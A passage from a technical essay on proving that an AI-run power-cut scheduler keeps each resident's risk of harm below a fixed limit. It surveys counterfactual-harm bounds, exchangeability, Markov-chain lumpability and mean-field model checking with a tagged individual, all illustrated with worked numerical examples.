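Without facts about the participants, the lower bound on the harmed share was zero for this change and for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. When Kallus included the facts collected before the experiment, all three lower bounds rose above zero, and so did the lower ends of their confidence intervals. Some people must therefore have been worse off under each change, even though the facts predicted employment rather poorly. The bounds don't identify these people, but Kallus suggests looking first at the groups for whom the average effect is negative.

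The calculation needs estimates of μ0 and μ1 for each combination of facts, and the model that supplies them may be wrong. Even then, Kallus's method gives valid bounds in a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities, though they may be wider than necessary. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) extends this protection to a much wider class of quantities. In large samples, its confidence bounds hold however inaccurate the outcome model is. A sound verifier would need this property, because a poor model could then prevent the operator from getting a certificate but could not produce a false one.

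However, both methods bound an average over the population. The operator has made a promise to each resident, so it needs a separate upper bound for each combination of recorded facts. If the model is missing a variable, even these bounds apply to averages over people with different risks.

### Getting the upper bound below the limit

An operator that wants to promise not to hurt people who would otherwise have been safe has to bring the upper bound on the harmed share below ε. The most direct way is to keep 1 − μ1, the absolute risk with the AI system in charge, below ε. The harmed share cannot exceed this risk, so it stays below ε whatever the baseline.

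No scheduler can reduce a resident's risk from all causes to 1 in 100,000 a year, but the operator could promise to limit a narrower risk. Let H_i be the event that a resident's ventilator runs out of power during a cut. The operator may be able to hold the probability of H_i below ε by keeping cuts shorter than the battery life or delivering a generator, without modelling the rotation rule. This test is stricter but simpler, since it also counts failures that the old rule would have caused anyway. It doesn't work for falls or road accidents, which also happen without power cuts.

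Recording more facts about people can also narrow the range. In a simulation by Kallus, the range shrank from 0–50% to a single value of 25% as the facts became more predictive. This works less well for rare harms. Suppose a new variable shows that nine in ten residents face no risk under either schedule and the rest face a risk of 10% under each. The upper bound is now zero for nine residents in ten, which is a real improvement for a per-person promise, but it is 10% for the others, so the average is still 1%. The average falls only if the facts identify people whose risks under the two schedules add up to more than 100%, and no medical record can identify in advance who will be hurt in a road accident.

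The operator can also assume something about how the cuts cause harm. If the scheduler can only help a resident, counterfactual harm is zero. If it can only hurt, counterfactual harm equals the risk increase, which the operator can learn from data on each schedule. For some residents, such an assumption has a physical basis. Suppose the scheduler gives a resident the same cuts as the rotation rule, except that each ends earlier. A battery that lasts through the longer cuts also lasts through the shorter ones, so the scheduler can't make this resident's ventilator fail. But many residents will get cuts at new times, and for them neither assumption is safe. Ji and colleagues quote the econometrician Charles Manski's principle that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

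### A decision aid with a limit on harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows what an assumption of this kind can achieve. It studies software that helps an expert classify something, such as a skin condition, by offering a shortlist from which the expert must choose. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they harm the person concerned if the expert would have been right without the list and is wrong with it.

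The main assumption is that removing wrong answers from a list never causes an expert to miss the right one. Harm then occurs only when the expert would have been right without the list, but the list leaves out the right answer. One can count these cases before anyone uses the software, using answers that experts gave on their own.

No experiment can confirm this assumption, because it compares two answers by the same expert to the same case. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption, that a shorter list containing the right answer never lowers the *probability* of success. This assumption can be tested by experiment, but it gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the harm calculated under the stronger assumption, and the upper end adds every case in which the expert was wrong alone and the list contains the right answer. These cases are added because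 experts given a list with the right answer fail at most as often as they do alone, but might fail on different cases. In practice, the range was often wide.

To keep average harm below a chosen limit α, their method adjusts how long the lists are. It measures the harm rate Ĥ on n past cases and accepts a setting if

(n × Ĥ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. The test used 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with harm limits of 1% and 5%. The method usually chose settings that kept harm within the limit, but it often rejected acceptable settings too. Every system that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings were not acceptable under the 1% limit. A second dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used the shortlists, showed the same trade-off. These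 results rely on the stronger assumption.

Under the formula, certifying a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 99,999 past cases, even if none of them involved harm. The limit also applies to the average over all cases, which Straitouri and colleagues warn could hide large differences between demographic groups.

### The dispute in precision medicine

Medical statisticians disagree about whether harm that nobody can observe should influence decisions. Much of the argument concerns an invented trial of a treatment for a deadly disease, in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. Kallus's formula puts the share of patients harmed by the treatment between 0% and 21%.

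Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) bases its case for taking this harm into account on a second source of data, records of patients who chose whether to take the treatment. The trial results are identical for women and men, but the records differ. Combining the two sources shows that the treatment harms no women and 21% of men.

In the records, 49 of every 100 men choose the treatment and recover. That accounts for the whole 49% recovery rate in the trial's treated group, so men who would decline the treatment never recover if they receive it. Another 21 of every 100 men decline the treatment and recover, which accounts for the whole recovery rate in the trial's untreated group, so men who would choose the treatment never recover without it. Treating every man would therefore save 49 of every 100 men and kill another 21, who would have recovered without treatment.

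Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would treat whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery, given what the doctor knows about the patient, because no other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries. Suppose a doctor instead treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 49% and the probability of harm is 21%. Since 49 is less than 3 × 21 = 63, the doctor treats none of them, and 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient's outcome under the treatment he didn't receive is a meaningful quantity, and they think it implausible that volunteers in a trial resemble the patients in the records closely enough to justify combining the two sets of data.

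In this example, the doctor could ask each man whether he would choose the treatment. Treating only those who say yes would save 70%. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) uses the same information to argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for detecting harm. The treatment raises the risk of death from 30% to 100% among men who would decline it, an ordinary risk increase in a group that a doctor can identify. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever the combined data show that counterfactual harm must be above zero, the data also show a risk increase among either the patients who would choose the treatment or those who would decline it.

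That theorem is about lower bounds, which can help show that a policy does harm. A verifier needs an upper bound to show that harm stays below a limit. If both groups have the same risk, the lower bound is zero, but the upper bound may still be far above ε.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, make use of the upper bound. They give the harm-aversion weight λ its earlier meaning, so the doctor treats if the probability of harm is below the average gain in recovery divided by λ. The gain is 28 percentage points, so with λ = 2 harm has to be below 14%. The doctor need not know the exact probability of harm, only that it is below this threshold. Using the same trial and a different set of records, they calculate:

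| Data and assumptions | Patients harmed | Largest λ that still justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0–21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and records | 0–16% | 1.75 |
| Trial and records; treatment lowers no patient's *chance* of recovery | 0–11.5% | 2.44 |
| Trial and records; treatment never prevents a recovery | 0% | No limit |

The assumption in the third row, which Watson and Beckers call stochastic monotonicity, is enough to justify treatment at λ = 2. Under this assumption, a patient whose chances improve with treatment may still die after it when he would have recovered without it. The data can contradict the assumption but can't prove it.

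For the power cuts, assuming stochastic monotonicity lowers the upper bound only from 1% to 0.99%. If the scheduler raises nobody's risk and the average stays at 1%, everybody's risk is the same under both schedules. In Watson and Beckers' models, any randomness that remains after all the causes are fixed is independent between the two schedules, so this is again the case of completely reshuffled accidents.

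Beckers and colleagues see the dispute as a simplified version of their own disagreement over defaults. Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case λ = 0, and Mueller and Pearl effectively make no treatment the default, as Richens and colleagues do. Beckers and colleagues also note that the debate is only about harm to single individuals, although health policy usually concerns groups. The operator's problem involves both, because the operator has to keep a promise to each person with one schedule for everybody.

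### Limiting only the risk increase

In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud defend a definition of harm that avoids unobservable outcomes. Under this definition, a treatment harms a patient if it makes the expected outcome worse, given the relevant facts about that patient. They derive this from the medical standard of due care. If trials show that two treatments have the same survival rate, a doctor who prescribes either one has taken due care, even though some patients who die would have survived with the other.

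For the operator, this means requiring μ0 − μ1 ≤ ε for every combination of recorded facts. Separate data on each schedule are enough to check this.

The average effect can be zero even when a change harms some people, as another example by Kallus shows. In it, a change affects four equally common types of people. The first do well either way, the second badly either way, the third well only with the change, and the fourth well only without it. The success rate is 50% with or without the change, so the average effect is zero, but the change harms the fourth type, a quarter of the population.

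Whether the limit on the risk increase is adequate for these people depends on what makes them different. If only chance does, everyone had a 50% risk before the change and has a 50% risk after it, so nobody is put at greater risk and the change should pass. But suppose the fourth type are patients whose clinic loses power under the new schedule. Their risk has risen from zero to 100%, and the change passes only because the model doesn't record which clinic they use. The outcome data are identical in the two cases, so the operator has to tell them apart by examining how the cuts cause harm, for example by tracing which clinics share a line with which districts.

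## Testing whether a population-level model implies a per-person bound

A model that traces every resident's clinic and power line takes a lot of work to build and is slow to check. A population-level model has far fewer possible states because it holds only counts, averages or fractions. For example, the number of victims among 10 million residents can take only 10,000,001 values, while a model that records whether each resident is a victim has 2^10,000,000 possible states.

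### Two worlds with the same counts

Suppose there are 100 dangerous cuts in a year, and each one seriously harms exactly one new resident. In one world, each victim is picked at random from the residents who are still unharmed. In the other, the victims come from a list of 100 names fixed before the year began. Both worlds have the same number of victims at every moment. But in the world with random victims, each resident's risk for the year is 100 in 10 million, which is exactly ε, while in the world with the list, 100 people have a risk of 1.

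Any quantity calculated from the counts, including their whole course over the year, has the same value in both worlds, so a test based on the counts alone must give the same result for both. If both worlds pass, the test is unsound, and if both fail, it rejects a world that meets the limit. Even perfect knowledge of the counts therefore protects individuals no better than a cap on the expected total. The tightest upper bound on a given resident's p_i that follows from the counts is the probability of having any victim at all, which is 1 here.

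Software engineers run into the same problem when they shrink a model by merging states that differ only in which individual is which. In *A State Space Tool for Models Expressed In C++ (tool paper)*, Valmari (2015) checked a model of customers in a ring who take turns using a shared resource. Treating all rotations of the ring as one state reduced the model for ten customers from 81,933,120 states to 8,193,312. The smaller model is enough to check that no two customers ever use the resource at once. But when Valmari checked whether one particular customer who requests access always gets it, the tool wrongly reported a failure, because the rotation gave this customer a new number just before its turn. Adding a variable to keep track of the customer corrected the result but undid the entire reduction in states. Valmari regards this as a problem with the symmetry method in general. Mixing up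 individuals in this way could also hide a real failure.

### When people are interchangeable

Dividing 100 expected victims by 10 million residents gives ε. This division proves the per-person bound if the residents are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels changes no probability in the model.

Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, use a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that explains why. Once we fix the number of victims, every possible set of victims of that size is equally likely. If two out of three people come to harm, for example, there are three possible pairs, and each person belongs to two of them, so each has a risk of 2/3. With k victims among N people, each person's risk is k/N. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

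p_i = (expected number of victims)/N.

The residents' outcomes don't have to be independent. In one of Niepert and Van den Broeck's examples, each additional pair of smokers makes a state of the population more probable by a fixed factor, so whether one person smokes depends on whether the others do. The people are still exchangeable, because only the number of smokers matters. The formula likewise holds for a blackout that harms all the residents together.

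People across a whole region are rarely exchangeable, but people within a smaller group may be. Rougier's *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (2015) describes how to assume exchangeability within groups but not across them. Each person's risk is then the expected number of victims in their group divided by the group's size. For the 50 ventilator users, this gives the correct figure of 1% each, but only if the model counts victims in that group separately from other victims.

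Rougier treats exchangeability as the analyst's choice to ignore everything about people except their group and their answers. This is reasonable for one of his examples, a survey of how happy voters are with their mayor, but it is not enough for a harm bound. An operator that has never seen the list of 100 names would consider all 10 million residents equally likely to come to harm, even though the people on the list are certain to. The process that causes the harm must itself be exchangeable, including the grid, the residents' health and devices, and the scheduler.

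Exchangeability fails when people differ in ways the model doesn't record, as with the two ventilator users hidden in a class of 10,000. It also fails when a policy can distinguish between people. If a scheduler can switch off each flat on a street separately and always starts with the lowest account number, the resident with that number is affected by every cut, even if all the residents are equally healthy and have identical flats.

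To check the scheduler, the operator can swap two residents' records, account numbers included, and see whether their chances of a cut swap too. *Process Symmetry in Probabilistic Transducers* (2020) studies how to decide whether a probabilistic system has this property for every reordering of its users. It is enough to prove the property for swapping the first two residents and for moving everybody one place along the list, because any other reordering is a sequence of these two. The world model's starting state and update rules must have the same symmetry.

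Approximate symmetry can also be enough if the average risk is below the limit ε. If no two residents' risks differ by more than d, nobody's risk is more than d above the average. An average of 4 in a million with a d of 6 in a million would therefore meet the limit. But when the average equals ε, as it does with 100 expected victims, any difference between residents' risks puts somebody over the limit.

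### Ordinary and exact lumpability

Many population-level models are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Modellers can make a chain smaller by lumping, which means merging states into groups. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives the example of a weather chain with sun, rain and snow, where rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because the chance of sun tomorrow is the same after either. This condition, called *ordinary lumpability*, requires any two states in the same group to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

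A chain models two residents, Ada and Ben. Each month there is a 2% chance of an accident that harms one of them, and after an accident the state never changes. The chain has three states: "nobody harmed", "Ada harmed" and "Ben harmed". To get a model of counts, we merge the last two into "one person harmed".

| | Even chain | Lopsided chain |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of moving from "nobody" to "Ada" | 1% | 2% |
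| Monthly chance of moving from "nobody" to "Ben" | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of one victim after two months, from the merged model | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| Ada's true risk after two months | 1.98% | 3.96% |
| Ben's true risk after two months | 1.98% | 0% |

Both chains are ordinarily lumpable, because neither ever leaves "Ada harmed" or "Ben harmed" once it gets there. Michel and Siegle (2024) explain in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* that ordinary lumpability makes the group totals correct at every step, whatever the starting probabilities. But the merged model is identical for the two chains, so it can't show that Ada bears all the risk in one of them. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities* that ordinary lumpability doesn't let one recover the probabilities of single states.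 It is a weak condition, since merging every state into one group always satisfies it.

*Exact lumpability* instead concerns the probabilities of moving into a state. For each group, the total probability of moving in from its states must be the same for any two states that we want to merge. This holds in the even chain, where the probability of moving from "nobody" is 1% for both "Ada" and "Ben", but fails in the lopsided chain, where it is 2% for "Ada" and 0% for "Ben".

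If the states in each group are equally likely now and the arrivals are equal, the states stay equally likely at every step through the year. Dividing the group's total probability by its number of states then gives Ada and Ben 3.96%/2 = 1.98% each. In the full region, the group "37 victims" contains every possible set of 37 people. Exact lumpability keeps these sets equally likely, so each person's risk is again the expected number of victims divided by N. The swap test helps here too, because a chain that is unchanged when people trade places satisfies both conditions.

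The starting probabilities must also be equal within each group. If Ada is more likely than Ben to have been injured before January, the merged model will be wrong about both, even if every later step is the same for both.

When arrivals are only roughly equal, Michel and Siegle's error bounds show how far the merged model may be from the truth. Starting with a group's probability spread evenly over its states, we take one step in the full chain. We then compare the result with one step in the merged chain, again spread evenly. Let τ be the largest total difference, summed over all states. After k steps, the total error is at most

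(error at the start) + k × τ,

and the error in any one person's risk is at most half of that.

In the lopsided chain, the full step gives Ada 2% and Ben 0%, but the merged step gives them 1% each, so τ is 2%. After two months, the merged model gives each a 1.98% risk, with a possible error of 2 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 3.98%, just above Ada's true risk. With hourly steps, τ would have to be below about 2 in a billion to keep the possible error within ε over a year. Calculating τ also requires the full chain, so somebody still has to describe the individuals.

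### A proven maximum for each group

A population-level model doesn't need symmetry if it stores, for each group, a number u that no member's risk exceeds. The per-person bound then holds if every u is at most ε. This takes one line to prove, but finding a valid u is harder, partly because people move between groups.

One way is to work backwards from the end of the year. Let h_t(g) be the highest risk that a cut at time t poses to any member of group g, and let u_t(g) be the limit on a member's risk from time t onwards. Then we can set

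u_t(g) = h_t(g) + the largest u_{t+1}(g′) over all groups g′ that a member of g could be in next.

After the last cut, u is zero. In the earlier example, two districts have dangerous cuts in different seasons, and each is exactly at the permitted yearly risk, ε. In summer, u is ε for the district with the summer cuts. In winter, u for the other district is ε plus the largest summer value its residents could face. If they can move to the first district in spring, that value is ε, so u is 2ε, which correctly shows that the limit fails and which an average for each district would not reveal.

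Maximums are often too cautious when a group is too broad. *Magnifying Lens Abstraction for Stochastic Games with Discounted and Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) applies *magnifying-lens abstraction* to games of chance and strategy. This technique keeps an upper and a lower bound for every group of states and splits the groups whose bounds are too far apart. For the region's 100,000 users of powered medical devices, the bounds on added risk might be 0 and 1%. Splitting off the 50 ventilator users could lower the upper bound for the remaining 99,950 to 3 in a million, which is within the limit. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for models of decisions and random events. The bounds for an abstract state hold for every detailed state it represents.

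Dalrymple and colleagues have a related notion of a *sound abstraction*. Let X be the set of detailed states, and let f be the rule that gives the probabilities for the next one. An abstraction consists of another set of states A, a relation a that links detailed states to abstract ones, and a rule g for moving within A. It is sound if

f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

reading each side from left to right. In words, if we take a detailed step and then translate the result into A, we never get anything that goes beyond what we get by translating first and taking an abstract step.

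Soundness in this sense doesn't guarantee that a verifier can use a model to check a per-person bound. Suppose *a* replaces the names of the victims with their number, and *g* adds one victim at each dangerous cut. The result is a sound abstraction of both the world with random victims and the world with the list. A verifier can use it to prove that the year has no more than 100 victims, which is true in both worlds, but can't use it to prove that *p_i* ≤ ε, because that is true in only one of them and no state in *A* contains person *i*. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models that are verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, but even a level 4 model would not be enough to verify a per-person bound if its states were counts.

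### What group averages reveal about individuals

Someone using a population-level model is in much the same position as a researcher who has access only to published averages. In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that the relationship between two variables can differ depending on whether it is measured across group averages or across individuals. For example, US states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Drawing conclusions about individuals from such averages is now called the ecological fallacy.

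Three years later, Duncan and Davis proposed calculating the range of individual relationships that fit the averages. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, ten of whom use ventilators, and five residents are harmed. Anywhere from zero to five of those harmed could be ventilator users, so the harm rate among ventilator users is between 0 and 50%.

Assumptions can narrow the range. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) derives the narrowest possible bounds for researchers who know only whether an association is positive or negative. In the district, it seems safe to assume that ventilator users are harmed at least as often as their neighbours. That raises the lower end to 0.5%, the district's average, but leaves the upper end, the one that matters for a harm limit, at 50%.

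Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, tested how much real averages reveal. The data were each county's pass rates in the 2019 English and maths exams for grades 3 to 8, for four counties in Rhode Island. Moon also had the share of pupils in each county who were white, the share who were economically disadvantaged and the share who were still learning English, but not how these traits overlapped. Moon wanted to find the gap in pass rates between white and non-white pupils who were alike in the other two traits.

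The three traits give eight types of pupil. Moon's method searches every possible mix of types in each county and every possible pass rate for each type, and keeps the combinations that reproduce the published figures. The smallest and largest gaps among these combinations are the bounds.

For maths, the gap among pupils who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English could be anywhere from −97 to +90 percentage points. For the other three comparisons, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100, so the data did not narrow the range at all. Moon then assumed that disadvantaged pupils pass less often than otherwise similar pupils in the same county. This narrowed the first range only to between −91 and +90 points, and every range still included zero.

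Moon argues that such data can never determine even the sign of a gap without further assumptions, because equal pass rates for all the types in a county always fit that county's average. This argument holds for a gap within one county but is too strong for a statewide gap. If one county had only white pupils, who all passed, and another had only non-white pupils, who all failed, the county averages would show the sign of the statewide gap. Group averages can therefore be informative when a group contains only one type of person, such as a district consisting of a single care home. Even then, the average reveals an individual's risk only if the residents are interchangeable.

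Averages can sometimes refute an assumption, though. When Moon also assumed that pupils of the same type pass at the same rate in every county, no combination of pass rates reproduced the published figures. An operator could use the same test on the claim that residents with the same recorded facts face the same risk in every district, although a claim that passes may still be false.

The operator may have more data than Moon did, such as a file of who uses which device alongside the number of victims in each district. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) describes the same situation in elections, where much is known about each voter but the ballot is secret, and notes that results for this case remain limited. It also strongly recommends routinely checking how sensitive the conclusions are to the assumptions.

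### A checklist for a per-person claim

Someone who receives a population-level model and a promise about each person can check the following:

1. Look for person i in the model's state. If the state holds only counts or averages, ask for the separate argument that connects them to individuals.
2. If the argument is that people are interchangeable, ask within which groups, and divide each group's expected victims by the size of that group.
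3. Swap two members of a group, account numbers included, in both the scheduler and the world model. Their risks should swap too.
4. If the argument is that the model is lumpable, ask whether the proof covers arrivals and the starting probabilities. If the lumping is approximate, add the possible error to everybody's risk.
5. If the model gives a maximum for each group, check that the proof covers people who move from one group to another during the year.
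6. If no such argument is available, use the probability that anybody at all comes to harm as the upper limit on each person's risk.

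## Following one individual inside a large-population model

A model of counts does not represent person i, but a modeller can represent one person separately. This *tagged individual* has their own state and transition rates, while everyone else enters the model only through counts or averages.

With exact counts the model is still far too large. If each of 10 million residents is connected, cut off or harmed, there are about 50 trillion possible sets of counts, and following one resident alongside them triples that number. Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, replace the counts with their average course over time, which leaves only the tagged resident's three states. Their method has four steps:

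1. List the states a person can be in and the events that move people between them. The rate of each event may depend on how many people are in each state. The counts then form a Markov chain in continuous time.
2. Divide the counts by N to get the fraction of people in each state, x, and solve the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). F adds up the changes that the events make, each multiplied by its rate.
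3. Find the tagged person's own rates. If people leave a state at a total rate of R per hour and n people are in it, each of them leaves at a rate of R/n. Putting the solution x(t) into these rates gives a small Markov chain with a table of rates Q(x(t)) that changes over time.
4. Make the harmed state permanent and solve dP/dt = P·Q(x(t)), where P lists the tagged person's probabilities of being in each state. The probability of the harmed state at the end of the period is p_i, which we compare with ε.

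One further equation gives the risk for every possible starting date, which is useful if the limit applies to every 12-month period.

### A six-hour shortage

Suppose the region is short of power for six hours one winter evening. Let x be the fraction of homes still connected. The scheduler cuts off each connected home at a rate of 0.375x per hour, because more connected homes mean more load to shed. It reconnects each home at a rate of 0.5 per hour, so cuts last two hours on average. Residents without power come to serious harm at a rate of 1 in a million per hour. That is too rare to affect x noticeably, so

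dx/dt = −0.375x² + 0.5(1 − x).

If everyone starts the evening connected, the solution is x(t) = (6 + 2e^−t)/(9 − e^−t), which falls from 1 towards 2/3.

The tagged resident lives on one of a few lines that take twice as long to reconnect. If q is the probability that this home has no power, then

dq/dt = 0.375x(t)(1 − q) − 0.25q.

| | Ordinary resident | Tagged resident |
|---|---|---|
| Connected → cut off, per hour | 0.375x(t) | 0.375x(t) |
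| Cut off → connected, per hour | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cut off → harmed, per hour | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected hours without power | 1.69 | 2.22 |
| Risk from five such evenings | 8.4 in a million | 11.1 in a million |

If there are five such evenings a year and no other cuts, an ordinary resident's risk from the cuts is within the limit of 10 in a million, but the tagged resident's is above it.

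### The fast simulation theorem

Step 3 treats the rest of the population as if it followed its average course exactly. The *fast simulation theorem* justifies this for very large populations. Let Z_N(t) be the tagged person's true state in a population of N, and z(t) their state in the simplified chain, with both driven by the same chance events as far as possible. For any finite period T,

P(Z_N(t) ≠ z(t) at some time t ≤ T) → 0 as N → ∞.

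In words, the chance that the simplified history ever departs from the true one shrinks to zero as the population grows. The theorem assumes that:

- each event involves a fixed number of people, however large the population is;
- the fractions of people in each state at the start approach fixed values as N grows;
- a small change in the fractions changes each person's rates by at most a proportional amount, even when hardly anyone is in a state;
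- people in the same state are interchangeable.

The theorem also covers any fixed number of tagged people, whose histories become independent of one another in the limit.

Bortolussi and Hillston prove that above some population size N₀, checking the risk against ε gives the same result in the true model and the simplified one, but they don't show how large N₀ is. They have to exclude the case where the simplified risk equals ε exactly, because the true risk might then approach ε from above and exceed it in every finite population.

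### Speed and accuracy in tests

Bortolussi and Hillston tested the method on computers that send requests to servers and sometimes give up waiting. Its results agreed closely with 10,000 simulated runs, even with only 15 machines. However, in one of their examples the probability is about one in six, and estimating it from 10,000 runs gives a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. That error is about 370 times ε (1 in 100,000), so the agreement is little evidence that the method is accurate for risks that small.

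*On-the-fly Fast Mean-Field Model-Checking* (Latella, Loreti and Massink, 2013) presents FlyFast, a tool for models that move in time steps. The fraction of the population in each state, μ(t), changes according to μ(t + 1) = μ(t)·K(μ(t)), where K gives the probabilities of moving between states. FlyFast follows the tagged individual alongside these fractions and generates states only as needed.

The example is a computer worm that infects a healthy machine at each step with probability 0.1 plus 0.2 times the fraction of machines on which it is already active. The worm is dormant at first and becomes active with probability 0.4 per step. If all machines start healthy, the tagged machine has a 4% chance of an active worm within two steps and a 10% chance within three. Eight machines with four states each have 65,536 joint states, and exact checks of three properties took between 3 and 217 seconds.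 FlyFast took less than a second, whatever the population size.

*Efficient Checking of Individual Rewards Properties in Markov Population Models* (2015) extends Bortolussi and Hillston's method to quantities that accumulate, which they call rewards. They modelled a bike-sharing scheme with 300 members, 100 bikes and 150 parking slots, and calculated a member's spending, dissatisfaction, and spending before giving up on the scheme. At the end of the period, the results differed from the averages of 1,000 simulated runs by 0.4%, 0.5% and 2.3% respectively.

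| Test | Population | Time using averages | Time for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and servers (Bortolussi and Hillston) | 15 and 150 | About 0.2 s | 100 to 1,000 times longer (simulation) |
| Computer worm (Latella and colleagues) | 8 in the exact check | Under 1 s | 3 to 217 s (exact check) |
| Bike sharing (Bortolussi and Hillston) | 300 | 0.12 to 1.10 s | 677 to 6,885 s (simulation) |

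Rewards are well suited to adding up a resident's risk over time. If each hour without power carries a "reward" of 1 in a million, the resident's expected total for the year is an upper bound on p_i. Some dangers also depend on timing, such as a second power cut that comes before a battery has recharged. Bortolussi and Lanciani (2015), in *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties*, give the tagged individual a clock so they can calculate, for example, the probability of catching a disease again within five time units of recovering.

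*Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations* (Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi, 2017) adds random fluctuations around the average and corrections for finite populations. Its methods can also estimate the probability that more than a given fraction of people have the same outcome. That would help with a separate limit on disasters, but these methods give approximations, not proven bounds.

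### Is 10 million people enough?

A sound verifier needs an upper bound on the error at N = 10 million. Bortolussi and Hillston describe the error bounds known in 2012 as very loose and dependent on the length of the period. An error of 1/√N would be about 3 in 10,000, some thirty times ε, while an error of 1/N would be 1 in 10 million, a hundredth of ε.

In a population of N people, the fraction in a given state typically differs from its average course by an amount of order 1/√N. A tagged person's probability of being in that state is an average over these deviations. Upward and downward deviations largely cancel, leaving an error proportional to their square, which is of order 1/N. Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models*, prove an error of this order for expected values in models with time steps. *Mean Field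 and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) proves it for each individual's probabilities in a population whose members may all differ.

An error "of order 1/N" has an unspecified constant, and a constant of 200 would make the error twice ε. Gast and colleagues give formulas for the leading part of the error, so a modeller can correct for it, but the correction does not bound the error that remains. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023) gives explicit expressions for how large N must be, but these apply to population fractions, not to one person's risk.

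*Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (2024) comes closest to what a verifier needs. It proves that the error in any person's probability of being in any state at time t is at most

2Mt · e^(2Mδt) · r.

Here r is the largest influence one person has on another's rates, δ is the largest total influence everybody else has on one person, and M is a constant of the model. The bound applies to a version of the method with a separate equation for each person. In the six-hour shortage, that version is almost identical to the one above because nearly all homes follow the same equation.

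For the shortage, δ is 0.375 per hour and r is 0.375 divided by 10 million. With M = 1, the bound after six hours is about 4 in 100,000, or four times the annual allowance.

The bound is more useful if we apply it to the probability of being without power instead of the probability of harm. Harm occurs at a rate of 1 in a million per hour without power, so the error in the risk of harm is at most 1 in a million × 6 hours × 4 in 100,000, or about 2 in 10 billion. Over five evenings, each starting with everyone connected, that adds up to about 1 in a billion. Even with M = 2, it would be only about 2 in 10 million. Both verdicts in the table therefore hold for a population of 10 million, and the ordinary resident's risk is provably within the limit in this model. The same method should work for other rare harms if the model gives a reliable rate of harm for each state.

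The bound becomes meaningless over long periods without a fresh start. If the shortage lasted all year, the exponent 2Mδt would be 6,570. In many systems, disturbances die out, so errors needn't keep growing. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) studies long-run errors and reports that, for populations of identical members, this kind of stability is central to an earlier bound of order 1/N on the mean-square error. But that bound is for population fractions, and a mean-square error of order 1/N means a typical error of order 1/√N. The paper's own long-run analysis also concerns fractions, while the earlier results it cites for individuals cover only finite periods. A year-long bound for each person would need a long-run analysis that applies to individuals.

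### Where the method fails

A population of 10 million does not make the approximation accurate if the tagged person's risk depends on a small group. Suppose the operator sends emergency generators to the region's 50 ventilator users during a cut. Each user's chance of getting one depends on how many of the other 49 are waiting, so the relevant N is 50 and an error of order 1/N is around 2%. The smoothness assumption can also fail. If the fleet can make a fixed number of deliveries per hour, each person's delivery rate is that number divided by the number of people waiting. Bortolussi and Hillston show that such a rate grows without limit as the fraction of people waiting approaches zero.

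Close ties between people cause a related problem. *Accuracy criterion for mean field approximations of Markov processes on hypergraphs* (2022) calls it very restrictive to assume that each individual can observe the whole population, since people usually interact with only a few others. If a ventilator user relies on one carer, the carer's influence r stays the same however many strangers live in the region. The 2024 network paper proves that, with δ bounded, the largest error for any individual vanishes only if r shrinks to zero. A modeller can handle a household by tagging every member. Two people with three states each have only nine joint states.

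Common shocks are more serious, because the averages follow a single fixed path. An event that disconnects millions of homes at once violates the assumption that each event involves a fixed number of people. Averaging the weather can also hide a danger. Suppose one winter in ten is so cold that power cuts give a resident a risk of 200 in a million, and other winters have no cuts. The resident's yearly risk is 20 in a million, twice the limit, but a model that uses average winter demand may show no shortage. The operator should therefore run the method separately for each kind of winter and each major grid failure, then weight the results by their probabilities. These runs should include rare combinations of events, which matter most and are the easiest to leave out.

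A resident whom the scheduler singles out, for instance by account number, needs a separate rate, as the resident on the slow line does. The method is fast enough to tag one person of every known type, since 10,000 types at 0.2 seconds each would take about half an hour. However, a type that nobody listed would go unchecked.

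## Proving the bound for every person without listing everyone

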